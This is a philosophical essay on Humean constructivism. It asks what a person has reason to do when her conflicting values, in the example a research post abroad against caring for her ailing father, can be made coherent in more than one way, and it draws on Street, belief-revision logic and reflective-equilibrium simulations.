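# When a person's conflicting values can be made coherent in more than one way

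## Judging what someone should value from within their own values

Humean constructivism is a view in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what, if anything, makes claims about value true. On this view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own values and the non-evaluative facts, and no values bind everyone. The philosopher Sharon Street set it out in papers published between 2008 and 2012. The view becomes awkward when a person's values clash, because two ways of removing the clash may fit those values equally well, and then it is unclear what could make one of them the right one. This problem affects both the person and anyone who acts on the person's behalf, whether a relative or an AI system.

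*Valuing* something means taking it to matter or to give one a reason to act, which is more than wanting it. A person's *standpoint* is the whole of what they value, including what they haven't put into words.

Take an invented person, Ines, who holds five judgments:

- J1: She ought to take a research post abroad this year.
- J2: She ought to look after her ailing father in person this year.
- J3: Developing her abilities matters.
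- J4: Standing by those who raised her matters.
- J5: She ought to tell her sister her decision by the end of the month.

She cannot do both J1 and J2. J3 supports taking the post, J4 supports staying with her father, and nothing on the list ranks either above the other.

### How a person can be wrong by her own lights

Street holds that "things are valuable ultimately because we value them" (2012, quoted in Greif's 2025 paper *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*). Suppose Ines judges that her father's illness is a reason for her to stay. On the more exact definition in Street's 2008 paper, *Constructivism about Reasons*, it is a reason just in case that judgment withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls this a subjectivist view, because Ines's reasons depend on what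 she in fact values. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, proposed the label "practical standpoint characterization" for the same idea, that a claim about reasons is true when it follows from the point of view of someone who already takes some things to be better or worse than others.

Ines does not have to carry out the scrutiny herself. As Greif explains, a person's values and the facts together settle her reasons, whether or not she has worked them out. Someone who knew her values or the facts better than she did could know her reasons better too.

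The rules of scrutiny come from what it is to make a judgment at all. Street gives the example of a traveller who says she judges that she has conclusive reason (a reason that settles the matter) to get to Rome immediately. She knows that flying is the only way. If, with all this clearly in mind, she also says she has no reason whatsoever to board a plane, Street argues that she does not really judge that she must get to Rome. On this view she is misusing the word "judge", much as someone without children misuses the word "parent" if he calls himself one.

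Now suppose the traveller doesn't realise that only a plane will get her to Rome in time. She still has a reason to board one. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* quotes Street's argument that judging oneself to have reason to do something already involves judging oneself to have reason to take the means, "whatever those may be". So if the traveller sees no reason to fly, she is mistaken by the standard of her own judgment that she has reason to go to Rome.

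Ann, another of Street's characters, values counting blades of grass above everything else and sees no point in buying a calculator. One can see that she is wrong about the calculator without thinking that grass is worth counting. On Street's view, there is no further question of whether she is wrong to value counting grass, unless something else she values counts against it. The same reasoning applies to Ines's J5. She cannot tell her sister a decision she has not made, so she has a reason to make up her mind before the end of the month, even if that has not occurred to her.

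Mere desires do not work like this. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog summary of Street's 2008 paper, recounts her case of a man who will die unless surgeons amputate his diseased leg. He can want both to live and to keep the leg without being confused. But if he values his life, he has a reason to have the operation, however little he feels like it. The contrast depends on Street using "desire" narrowly, to mean something like a passing conscious whim. The blogger concedes in the comments that a richer notion of desire might play the same role as her notion of valuing. On either meaning of "desire", Ines may dread the sickroom on a given morning and still hold J2.

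A person can also misjudge how much something matters to her. In Street's example, Alex weighs the pleasure of smoking against his future health and decides to smoke. But he also thinks he has strong reasons to finish certain projects in his seventies, which will require good health. By the standard of those projects, he is giving his health too little weight. Greif doubts that Street can count this as an error. Alex might hear the whole argument, say "To hell with it!" and light another cigarette, and it would then be hard to tell whether he has underrated something he values or now values it less. That seems a fair worry about people who have heard the argument and are unmoved, but it has less force when someone has never connected smoking with the projects.

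### What happens to J1 and J2

None of this yet tells Ines what to do about her father and the post, and applying the rule about means mechanically produces a contradiction. By J1, she has conclusive reason to take the post. She can take it only if she does not look after her father in person, so she has conclusive reason not to look after him in person. But by J2, she has conclusive reason to look after him in person. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street's work, derives the same kind of contradiction from the example of a woman who judges that she must eat the chili in front of her and that she must live a long, healthy life, unaware that the chili contains peanuts and that peanuts could kill her. The contradiction disappears if the reasons on each side are only *pro tanto* reasons, which count in favour of an option but can be outweighed, because a person can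 consistently have *pro tanto* reasons for each of two incompatible options.

A more formal treatment, Schwartz and Velasco's *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (2018), runs into similar trouble. They begin by correcting Street on a point of detail. They point out that Ann deliberates about grass and calculators, so what follows from her values is a decision, *to buy a calculator*. "Ann ought to buy a calculator" is the claim that this decision follows from her values, and it is true when the decision does follow. They then propose a precise definition of "follows", on which an act follows from a person's attitudes if she performs it in every possible world where her beliefs are true and she carries out all her plans.

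Ann passes this test easily. Ines fails it if J1 and J2 are treated as plans. The set of worlds in which she carries out both is empty, and anything is true of every member of an empty set. The definition therefore implies that she ought to take the post, ought to turn it down, and ought to do unrelated things such as dye her hair green. Schwartz and Velasco also have a looser definition for everyday cases, on which a person ought to do whatever ranks best by her values. That definition would not imply that Ines ought to dye her hair, but it requires a way to rank her options.

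*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* reaches a conclusion at the other extreme. In its example, a diner judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup, knowing that she cannot have both. On Street's own account of judging, neither of these counts as a judgment, so neither creates a reason. The diner therefore has no reason to order either dish, even though both are cheap and nourishing and she has already judged that she ought to eat something. The paper rightly finds this highly implausible.

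Ines is in a better position than the diner. Even if J1 and J2 cancel each other out, J3 and J4 do not conflict, since a person can think both that her abilities matter and that her father matters. She still needs a way to get from these general values to reasons for particular acts. The Rome rule will not provide one, because the post is probably not the only way for her to develop her abilities. Under Schwartz and Velasco's weaker test, a person has a reason to do something if doing it makes something she values more likely, so Ines has a reason to go and a reason to stay. But this test is generous. The paper about the diner objects to a similarly generous principle because it implies that a hungry person has some reason to kill herself, since that would end the hunger, and most people judge that they have no such reason at all. A constructivist who wants to say sensible things about Ines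 will need either to accept some absurdly slight reasons of this kind or to find a principled way to exclude them.

Suppose that can be done. Ines then has pro tanto reasons on both sides, but she cannot keep both J1 and J2 unchanged. She needs a *coherent resolution*, a revised set of values that no longer conflicts and differs from the original no more than necessary. One candidate gives up J1, and another gives up J2.

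### Why nothing outside the standpoint can arbitrate

On Street's view, no standard outside Ines's own standpoint determines which judgment she should give up. In her 2008 paper, Street denies that there are any "judgement-independent standards of correctness in the normative domain" (quoted in Greif), and she illustrates the point with two very simple organisms that each come across a poisonous plant. The one that values only its own survival has a reason to leave the plant alone, and the one that values only its own death has a reason to eat it. Neither organism's basic value is mistaken, because neither has another value against which to judge it.

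Ines has several values, so some of them can count against others. But a principle that decided between J3 and J4 would have to be one she accepts, at least implicitly, or it would have no bearing on her reasons. If she does accept one, say that parents come before careers, then it is already part of her standpoint and the conflict was never as deep as it looked. Her sister may firmly believe that family comes first, but whether a claim about Ines's reasons is true depends on Ines's standpoint, whoever makes the claim. The rules of judging don't help either, because they show that J1 and J2 cannot both stand but not which should go.

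Schwartz and Velasco insist that deliberation implicitly involves a rough ranking function that is independent of the values it ranks. They add that this function will probably not be very precise. A function that only counted how many of Ines's strong values each option satisfied might be independent in that sense. But it would be a poor way to decide between the options, because the total depends on how one counts. If nothing in Ines's standpoint favours one way of counting, then the choice of function brings in a standard from outside it.

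In Street's baseball analogy, whether a runner is safe depends on what happened on the field and what follows from the rules, not on the umpire's opinion. The analogy can be extended a little beyond her use of it. If the rulebook had two clauses that gave opposite calls on the same slide, and no clause to settle which prevailed, even a perfect umpire could not find the correct call.

Street (2006) defines realism about value as the claim that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. If one such truth is that a dying parent outweighs a career, then Ines ought to stay, however coherent the alternative. But realism does not guarantee an answer. *Value realism and idiosyncrasy* quotes the realist Thomas Nagel's remark that most of the things people pursue are "optional" and owe their value to the person's own aims and concerns. A realist of that sort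 might also conclude that neither the post nor the father is the better choice. Street rejects realism because evolution has shaped human judgments about value, an argument that Berker (2014) largely resists in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*

### The argument for indeterminacy

The difficulty can now take the form of a short argument:

1. A person's standpoint, together with the non-evaluative facts, fixes that person's reasons.
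2. Some standpoints support two incompatible resolutions equally well.
3. So, for people with such standpoints, no fact says which resolution to adopt.

Street appears to accept the inference. According to Greif, she grants that if a person's reasons depended on something as arbitrary as the order in which we considered their judgments, there would be no fact of the matter about what those reasons are.

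Realists are not the only critics of the claim that the standpoint fixes the reasons. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard think that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. (This probably would not help Ines, who could cite humanity on both sides.) *Applications in Metaethics* raises a different objection. Suppose the sister judges that Ines has conclusive reason to stay, and that staying requires turning down the post. By the sister's lights Ines has a reason to turn it down, but it does not follow that Ines has one. So the concept of judging does not by itself justify the step from "by her own lights she has a reason" to "she has a reason", and Street needs a substantive assumption to make it. This seems to be a real problem for her claim to have assumed nothing of substance about value. Still, anyone who denies that the standpoint fixes the reasons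 is rejecting Humean constructivism, and the question here is what follows if that view is right.

Those who accept the view disagree about how often a standpoint supports two resolutions equally well. Street allows that this can happen but is reluctant to find cases of it. According to *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)*, she expects that most conflicts can be resolved by consulting the person's implicit judgments about trade-offs or by giving priority to the deeper value, and she suspects that many supposed dilemmas come from not knowing enough. If Street is right, Ines probably already has a view about how much of a career one may give up for a parent but has never had occasion to state it. Greif thinks such cases are far more common. He denies that Street is entitled to her priority rule, and he sees little sign that people have judgments about the order in which to consider their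 values. If he is right on both counts, the view leaves even quite ordinary conflicts without an answer.

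## How one set of conflicting values yields several coherent ones

Street and Greif disagree about how often a person's values support two resolutions equally well. To make progress on that question, we need an exact definition of a resolution. If we treat a person's judgments as a list, a *coherent resolution* is a maximal consistent subset of that list. The subset is consistent if all the judgments in it can be true together, given the facts. It is maximal if adding back any judgment she left out would make it inconsistent. This second condition makes precise the idea that she should give up no more than she has to.

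### Dropping a judgment

Ines's five judgments allow 32 selections, from the empty one to the full list. Eight of these contain both J1 (take the post) and J2 (look after her father in person), so they are inconsistent. Most of the other 24 leave out too much. The selection J3, J4 and J5 is consistent, for instance, but Ines could put J1 back without any contradiction. Only two selections meet both conditions:

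- J1, J3, J4 and J5, which drops J2.
- J2, J3, J4 and J5, which drops J1.

Counting does not help her choose, since each resolution keeps four of her five judgments. Here too, the total depends on how the judgments are divided. Suppose Ines splits J2 into two judgments, that she ought to look after her father until June and that she ought to look after him from July. After the split, staying keeps five of the six judgments, while going keeps four. But she values the same things as before, and she could have reversed the result by splitting J1 instead.

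### Reinterpreting a judgment

People in Ines's position often try to avoid dropping either judgment. She might decide that she owes her father good care, whoever provides it. J2 then becomes J2*: she ought to see that he is well cared for this year. If she can find and pay for good carers, J2* is compatible with J1.

Henry Richardson developed this kind of repair in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). Specifying a norm, in his sense, means adding details about who should do what, when, how or for whom, while ensuring that whatever satisfies the narrower norm also satisfies the original. J2* is not a specification of J2, because hiring a nurse would satisfy J2* but would not be looking after him in person. J2 and J2* are better seen as two specifications of J4, the general judgment that standing by those who raised her matters. Ines would be returning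 to J4 and specifying it differently.

*Principlism uncodifiability and the problem of specification* describes the method as a common response to abstract principles that don't settle particular cases. In Ines's case, though, it increases the number of possible resolutions from two to at least four. She could just as well reinterpret J1 as the judgment that she ought to make progress in her research this year, and then do some of that research from her father's house.

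A reinterpretation is not always better than a deletion. The list J1, J2*, J3, J4, J5 keeps the same four original judgments as the list that simply drops J2, and whether adding J2* makes up for the loss depends on why Ines held J2. If she cared only that her father had good care, J2 was a careless statement of her view and she loses nothing by replacing it. But if she wanted to be with him while there was still time, care from a nurse leaves out what mattered most to her. In *Specifying ends*, a chapter of a later book, Richardson considers a sceptic who grants that people deliberate about their ends but doubts that changing them in this way can be rational. A Humean constructivist has to answer that sceptic from within Ines's standpoint.

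### The same problem in the logic of belief

Logicians faced a similar problem when they asked how someone should remove a claim from a body of beliefs. The standard theory comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Two of the three had previously studied changes in legal codes, where a legislature may have to repeal one of two provisions that clash.

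In these terms, Ines needs to stop accepting the conjunction "J1 and J2". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, anyone who gives up a conjunction must give up at least one of its parts. Logicians then consider the maximal subsets that no longer imply the conjunction, which for Ines's list are the same two resolutions as before. They distinguish three policies:

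- *Maxichoice*: keep one maximal subset whole.
- *Full meet*: keep only what all the maximal subsets share.
- *Partial meet*: select the best of the maximal subsets and keep what those share.

Ines keeps either J1 or J2 under maxichoice. She keeps J3, J4 and J5 under full meet, and has no judgment left about whether to go or stay. Partial meet gives one of these same results when there are only two subsets to select from, but it can give a different result when there are more. For example, a man has promised to visit Omar, Beth and Carla on Saturday but has time for only two of them. He has three maximal subsets, each with two promises. If he selects the two subsets that include the promise to Omar, that promise is all they share, so he gives up the other two promises even though he has time to keep one of them.

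Full meet has the advantage of needing no selection, but it has a serious drawback when logicians apply it, as they usually do, to a set that includes everything that follows from a person's beliefs. Because Ines accepts both J1 and J2, her enlarged set includes the conditional "if J3, then J1 and J2". (In the logician's sense of "if", a conditional is true whenever its second half is.) One maximal subset keeps this conditional and gives up J3, which has nothing to do with the conflict. Full meet keeps only what all the subsets share, so it drops J3, and J4 and J5 for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both full meet and maxichoice as having "highly unrealistic properties". This is a good reason to define Ines's resolutions on the judgments she holds and not on everything they imply.

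The other two policies require a rule for selecting among the subsets. The logic allows almost any rule, even quite disorderly ones. In Gärdenfors's more disciplined approach, a person ranks beliefs by how *entrenched* they are, meaning how useful they are in inquiry or deliberation, and gives up the least entrenched. If J2 is more entrenched than J1, Ines drops J1. But if the two are equally entrenched, his definition implies that she drops both. His postulates also imply that she can compare the entrenchment of any two of her beliefs, which seems doubtful in Ines's case. Since the postulates constrain the ranking without supplying it, a Humean constructivist must find one in her standpoint or do without it.

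### Weighing the two values

So far, Ines has either kept a judgment or dropped it. But J3 and J4 give her *pro tanto* reasons, and people normally weigh such reasons against each other. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams describes a simple way to represent this weighing. Someone has a box of goods and must choose between an arts charity and a charity for the homeless. Each option gets a number for how well it promotes the arts and another for how well it relieves suffering, and its overall value is a weighted average of the two. Williams thinks some weights are plainly wrong, such as those that give one value no importance. Between these extremes is a zone where no single weight is determinately correct, and the better charity depends on which weight from the zone one uses.

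Now score Ines's options out of ten, first for her career and then for her father's care. Going abroad (*Go*) scores 8 and 2, and staying at home (*Stay*) scores 3 and 7. Let *w* be the weight on career, so that the weight on care is 1 − *w*. Then:

- Value of Go = 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*
- Value of Stay = 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

Go and Stay are equally good when 2 + 6*w* = 7 − 4*w*, which gives *w* = 0.5. Go is better when *w* is higher, and Stay is better when it is lower.

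An *admissible weighting* is a way of trading one value against another that the person's standpoint does not rule out. For Ines, the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are admissible. Suppose she is sure that two points of career are never worth more than three points of care. Then 2*w* can be at most 3(1 − *w*), so *w* can be at most 0.6. If she is also sure that two points of care are never worth more than three points of career, *w* must be at least 0.4. These two judgments would produce her range, provided nothing else she values narrows it.

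| Weight on career | Go | Stay | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | Stay |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 4.6 | Go |

Street's hope that people have implicit views about trade-offs now has a definite meaning. If Ines discovered a further conviction that put *w* above 0.5, it would resolve the conflict, even if she still did not know *w* exactly. A conviction that only narrowed *w* to between 0.45 and 0.55 would not resolve it, because *w* could still be on either side of 0.5.

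One problem with using the middle of the range is that it depends on the scales. Ines could double every care score, so that Go gets 4 and Stay gets 14, without changing her mind about anything. Her two convictions about trade-offs then put *w* between 4/7 and 3/4, and the options are equal at 2/3. Some admissible weights still favour each option, but the middle of the new range is about 0.66, just below the point of equality, so the rule that produced a tie on the old scale now favours Stay. Because a weight has meaning only relative to the two scales, a weight of 0.5 does not mean that Ines cares equally about her father and her career.

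Most people couldn't report numbers this precise about themselves, and it may be a mistake to think a father's care has a score at all. But the numbers are useful because they show that Ines can have quite firm views about trade-offs and still have no answer.

### How often simulated reasoners face several best answers

Ines's figures are invented and were chosen to put the point of equality inside her range, so they do not show how often real conflicts have this structure. Computer simulations of *reflective equilibrium* provide some indirect evidence. In this method, associated with the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, a person starts with judgments about a topic, looks for principles that account for them, and then revises both in light of each other until they fit.

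Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned this into a program. Its materials are a small pool of sentences, with their negations, and a set of arguments that link them. A position consists of the sentences an imaginary reasoner accepts (her commitments) together with a theory, which is a set of principles drawn from the same pool. The program scores each position on three criteria:

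- *Account*: how closely the consequences of the theory match her commitments. The score falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something she does not accept.
- *Systematicity*: how much the theory implies from how few principles.
- *Faithfulness*: how many of her initial commitments she still holds. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The total score is a weighted average of the three. In the main examples, the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The program changes the theory to raise the score, then changes the commitments to raise it further, and repeats both steps until neither raises the score. Beisbart and colleagues also search all possible positions for those with the highest score, because the step-by-step process sometimes misses them.

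Their examples use seven sentences, *s1* to *s7*. The first, *s1*, implies *s3*, *s4*, *s5* and the negation of *s6*. The second, *s2*, implies *s5*, *s6*, *s7* and the negation of *s4*. One reasoner starts by accepting *s2*, *s3*, *s4* and *s5*, which is inconsistent because *s2* rules out *s4*. Her single best way to remove the conflict is to drop *s2* and adopt the principle *s1*, which accounts for *s3*, *s4* and *s5* together. A second reasoner starts with *s3*, *s4*, *s5*, *s6* and *s7*. These are consistent, but no single principle covers them all. If she adopts *s1*, she must reject *s6*, and she also drops *s7*. If she adopts *s2*, she must reject *s4*, and she also drops *s3*. The two positions score the same, and a random choice determines which one the program reaches. If she starts by rejecting *s6* instead of accepting it, the position with *s1* scores higher.

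Conflict and indeterminacy can therefore occur separately, since the reasoner with inconsistent commitments had one best answer and the reasoner with consistent commitments had two. Whether there is one best answer depends on how much support each side gets from everything else the reasoner accepts, which is roughly what Street says about people. Ines's list is too short and too evenly balanced to provide that support.

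Larger studies have since measured how often several answers come out best. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) ran the program on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each with two random starting points. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, a top-scoring position in which the theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Of these, 10,440 had only one such end point, while the other 3,181, or about 23 per cent, had more than one from the same starting point. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) summarises this by saying that a unique result for one person is fairly common but not universal.

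Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested a much wider range of set-ups in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They used pools of six to nine sentences with their negations, 200 sets of arguments, 20 random starting points for each size of pool and 36 ways to weight the three criteria. They also compared two scoring formulas and two methods of searching for improvements, which made 576,000 set-ups in all. More than one position had the highest score in 58 per cent of them (*General Ensemble Properties*, a chapter of the report). The share was 62 per cent with the original formula, which squares the penalties, and 54 per cent with a simpler one that does not.

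The figures of 23 and 58 per cent are closer than they look. Freivogel counted only full equilibria that the step-by-step process had reached, and used a single weighting, chosen because it produced many of them. The larger study counted every top-scoring position under all 36 weightings. Because a position includes a theory, some of the ties in the larger study may also be between two sets of principles rather than two sets of commitments. The settings also matter a great deal. With the simpler formula, the average number of best positions was between one and three under most weightings, but much higher under some that made account and faithfulness equally important. Freivogel and Cacean decline to draw general conclusions about how well the model performs.

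The arguments and starting points are random, unlike people's values, so we can't infer that a quarter or a half of human conflicts have no answer. The reasoners also hold every commitment equally firmly, which probably makes ties more common than they should be. The scores depend on counting a handful of sentences, and small whole numbers often coincide. If each commitment had its own strength, measured to several decimal places, exact ties would be rare. Beisbart and colleagues say that they could easily add differences in strength.

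But people's values do not have strengths that are precise to several decimal places. If Ines's standpoint fixes the strength of her values only within a range, different strengths from that range may favour different positions, as happened with *w*. A more realistic model would therefore remove many exact ties, but might replace them with ranges of strengths that favour different positions. Freivogel also expects larger problems to have more end points. A realistic application of the method easily involves more than a hundred sentences, and he thinks informal reasoning about so many is unlikely to produce unique answers more reliably than his small model does.

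People can also diverge because they handle a conflict differently. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models reasoners who meet cases one at a time. When a principle clashes with an intuition about a case, they may ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or tolerate a looser fit between the principle and the cases under it. The usual descriptions of reflective equilibrium don't specify which to do. Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that reasoners could reach different equilibria even when they shared a great deal, including their intuitions and initial principles. For a Humean constructivist, the person's standpoint must support a choice among these four responses, just as it must support a choice between J1 and J2.

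### The Bishop Stubbs objection

Bertrand Russell raised an older and more general worry about relying on coherence when he attacked the coherence theory of truth in 1906–7. On that theory, a proposition is true if it fits into a suitably coherent system of propositions. His example was "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder". William Stubbs was an English historian and bishop who was never hanged. But Russell pointed out that the sentence could belong to a system of falsehoods that was consistent in the way a good novel is. If coherence were enough for truth, it would be unclear why the sentence is false.

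The same worry applies to values. Some coherent sets of values imply that Ines should abandon her father without a thought, or spend her life counting blades of grass. If every coherent set of values gives her reason to act on it, she has reason to do almost anything.

Ralph Walker, a philosopher who wrote extensively on the coherence theory, thought Russell had misunderstood it. On his reading, the theory concerns coherence with what people believe, not with arbitrary propositions, and people's beliefs about Stubbs do not fit with his having been hanged. A constructivist can similarly reply that Ines must reach a coherent set of values from the values she has, and she does not value counting grass.

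Walker then argued that the reply fails if coherence is all there is to truth. On such a theory, the claim that people believe Stubbs died peacefully is itself true only because it fits the right system. A rival system can contain both "Stubbs was hanged" and "people believe that Stubbs was hanged". The theorist can rule out this system only if it is a plain fact that people hold certain beliefs.

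Hussain, in *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* (2012), uses this argument against some forms of constructivism. On one such view, the claim that Ines ought to stay is true because a certain procedure, properly followed, would endorse it. "Properly" sounds like an evaluative word. If it is, a constructivist about all practical evaluative claims must explain the claim about the procedure in the same way, by saying that the procedure would endorse that claim too, and so on without end. The claim that it is not the case that Ines ought to stay has an exactly parallel series. Each step in either series holds only if the next one does, and nothing outside the two series makes one of them hold rather than the other.

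Hussain distinguishes this from relativism. A relativist might say that Ines ought to stay according to her own standards but not according to her sister's. Hussain objects that, at the most fundamental level, nothing makes one verdict correct for anybody. He thinks this kind of constructivist needs to solve the problem, but he does not claim that it is fatal.

Humean constructivism can avoid the regress if it starts from facts that are not themselves evaluative. That Ines values her father's care is a fact about her psychology, and no further procedure is needed to make it true. The rules of scrutiny must also be non-evaluative, as Street holds they are. If she is right, both series stop at facts about Ines, but if the rules contain an evaluative standard after all, the regress returns. On Hussain's account, a constructivist who takes this route is reducing the evaluative to the non-evaluative,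 which is a respectable position but not a new type of metaethical theory. That seems acceptable here, since the question about Ines does not depend on whether the theory is new.

Suppose that Ines's actual values are a fixed starting point. How far do they limit the coherent sets of values she could reach? Freivogel tested something close to this when he examined the charge that "anything goes" in reflective equilibrium. He took 30 sets of arguments, each concerning seven sentences, and ran the program from all 2,186 possible starting points for each set. Typically about 870 of these reached a full equilibrium, and together they led to only about 22 different end points. So the demand for coherence rules out a good deal by itself, but it does not exclude any particular claim. In all 30 sets, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation in another.

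With a single starting point, by contrast, the end points together included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 runs. This supports the reply to Russell, at least in the model. A reasoner's starting point rules out nearly all of the wild possibilities, though it often leaves more than one end point.

Walker's reply works so well for Bishop Stubbs because nearly everything people believe about the bishop's death supports the same conclusion. There are no biographies, court records or letters that support a hanging about as well as they support a natural death. Ines's values rule out a life of counting grass just as firmly, but they conflict on the choice between the post and her father. Requiring her to start from those values doesn't resolve that conflict.

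## Whether stronger or deeper values decide the conflict

Ines's two resolutions are equally coherent, but one may still be truer to her. Street relies on this idea in her 2008 paper, where the more deeply held of two clashing judgments prevails. Depth depends on how strongly the person holds the judgment and on "how close to the center of her total web" of judgments it lies, a phrase that *Applications in Metaethics* quotes.

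The handout uses the name Beth for the woman who doesn't know that the nuts in her chili could kill her. Under Street's rule, her judgment that she must live a long, healthy life wins because, as *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains, it supports and is supported by many other things she thinks she has reason to do. For example, she might be saving for retirement and hoping to see her children grow up. Much of this would lose its point if she stopped caring whether she lived, but giving up the chili would only mean missing one lunch.

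Some conflicts also offer a chance to change direction. In the comments on *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)*, the blogger imagines Mark, a surgeon who has trained all his life to help the sick. Someone offers him a large sum to botch an operation, with little risk of legal trouble. Nearly everything Mark values counts against accepting, but he could take the money, drop his old values and live differently. The blogger's only objection is that this requires a much bigger overhaul, which he thinks is not a negligible reason. Depth measures how much a person gives up, so it seems to add this consideration to the definition of a coherent resolution. Without depth, a maximal consistent subset could keep "take the money" and drop everything incompatible with it, however much that was.

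### What the rule implies when two values are equally deep

The handout gives a more exact version of Street's rule. If a person judges that she has conclusive reason to do something, then she has conclusive reason to take the necessary means, as long as taking them does not conflict with anything she more deeply judges she has reason to do.

This gives the right answer for Beth, but it fails for Ines if J1 and J2 are equally deep. To take the post, she must stop looking after her father in person. That conflicts with J2, but since J2 is no deeper than J1, the rule implies that she has conclusive reason to stop. Likewise, she has conclusive reason to look after him, because this conflicts only with J1, which is no deeper than J2. Street introduced the rule to remove this kind of contradiction. The rule could be amended to require that the means not conflict with anything the person holds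 *at least as deeply*. Neither judgment would then give Ines a conclusive reason, and the rule would leave her choice open.

Letting depth decide conflicts also changes Street's theory. Her definition tests a judgment from the standpoint of the person's *other* judgments, and Greif notes that on Street's view no judgment can support itself. But if depth decides, a judgment's own strength counts in its favour. The handout concludes that the word "other" must be dropped from the definition, and that talk of what a standpoint "entails" is misleading when the method is to weigh one judgment against another.

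### Why the order of consideration matters

Without a rule of priority, the result can depend on which judgment one considers first. Ines could consider her five judgments one at a time and keep each one that is consistent with those she has already kept. She would then keep whichever of J1 and J2 came up first and have to reject the other. Of the 120 possible orders, 60 lead to the post and 60 lead to her father. A rule that puts deeper judgments first would exclude many of these orders, and if either J1 or J2 were deeper than the other, all the remaining orders would lead to the same choice.

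According to Greif, Street grants that if only an arbitrary order could decide the conflict, there is no fact of the matter. In *Practical Reason Not as Such*, Walden (2018) quotes Street's remark that a person's other judgments and the facts can be "insufficient to yield a result one way or another".

Walden points out an oddity in how Street's definitions handle such cases. Street defines what makes a judgment mistaken and counts all other judgments as correct. If nothing in Ines's standpoint counts decisively either way, "Ines ought to go" and "it is not the case that Ines ought to go" are both correct, which is hard to accept. Walden contrasts this with constructivism in mathematics, where a statement does not count as correct merely because nobody can construct a counterexample. If Street likewise required positive support for a judgment, neither claim about Ines would be correct, which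 fits better with saying that there is no fact of the matter.

### Greif's objection to the priority rule

Greif argues that Street is not entitled to put deeper values first. His argument, which he calls the formality objection, runs roughly as follows:

1. The procedure that determines a person's reasons may use only rules that are constitutive of valuing, meaning that someone who breaks them is not valuing at all.
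2. Someone who starts from a weaker value, and rejects a stronger one because of it, is still valuing.
3. So the rule that stronger values come first is not constitutive of valuing. It is an extra norm.
4. Without that rule, a person's reasons depend on an arbitrary order of consideration.

If all this is right, Street has to either add a substantive assumption about value or accept that there is often no fact about what people have reason to do.

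She can hardly reject the first premise, because she says her theory contains no substantive assumptions about value. *Two Essays on Constructivism* (Sankaran 2014) collects the constitutive rules she gives, which are also quite thin. One is the rule about means from the Rome example. Another is that nobody can knowingly judge both that something is a reason to act and that it isn't. A third is that someone who thinks only facts of a certain kind are reasons for an act cannot knowingly treat a fact of another kind as a reason for it. These rules exclude combinations of judgments, but they don't rank one judgment above another.

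Greif doubts that the concept of valuing could provide a ranking. He cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who observed that it is unclear how to formulate even the rule about means. Other authors defend different versions of the rule, and Street states it sometimes in terms of conclusive reasons and sometimes in terms of any reason. If the concept were precise enough to settle such questions, the right formulation should be fairly obvious.

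For the second premise, Greif describes Joe, who values his long-term health more than he enjoys smoking, but who reasons from his enjoyment of smoking that he does not need to live so long. This may be a bad way to value things, but Joe has not stopped valuing, since he bases his decision on something he values. Greif adds that if Joe had stopped valuing, he could not be mistaken about how much his health matters to him, which is a kind of mistake Street wants to allow for.

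This seems to show that the priority rule is not constitutive of valuing in general, but it might still be constitutive of valuing one thing *more than* another. It is hard to see what it would mean for Joe to value his health more than smoking if he had no tendency to favour his health when the two conflict. A tendency can fail on occasion, so Joe could smoke tonight, still value his health more, and be making a mistake by his own standards. A constructivist could therefore accept the second premise and deny that the rule is an extra norm.

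This reply, however, makes strength less useful. If valuing one thing more partly means tending to favour it, then Ines values her father's care more than her career only if she already tends to favour his care in conflicts like this one. She may not tend to favour either. In that case neither value is stronger, and the priority rule does not apply.

Street herself replies, in a footnote that *Applications in Metaethics* quotes, that the priority of deep judgments "doesn't reflect a substantive value". She says that the question is about one particular agent's reasons, and that in an important sense that agent *is* her strongest and most central values. On this view, giving more weight to Beth's deepest values is part of what it means to ask about Beth's reasons and not someone else's.

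The handout objects that it is itself a substantive assumption to say a person's identity determines her reasons. This is a fair objection to Street's claim of neutrality, but it applies equally to the basic idea that a person's standpoint fixes her reasons. Anyone who accepts that idea has already made an assumption of this kind, and the priority rule looks like a modest addition to it.

I think a bigger problem for anyone defending the footnote is that a person's shallower values are hers too. Beth's fondness for chili belongs to her as much as her wish to live does, even if it matters less. The fact that one value is more central to who she is does not explain why it should override the other completely. That explanation is plausible when the difference in depth is enormous, but it is less clear that the deeper value should take priority when the difference is slight.

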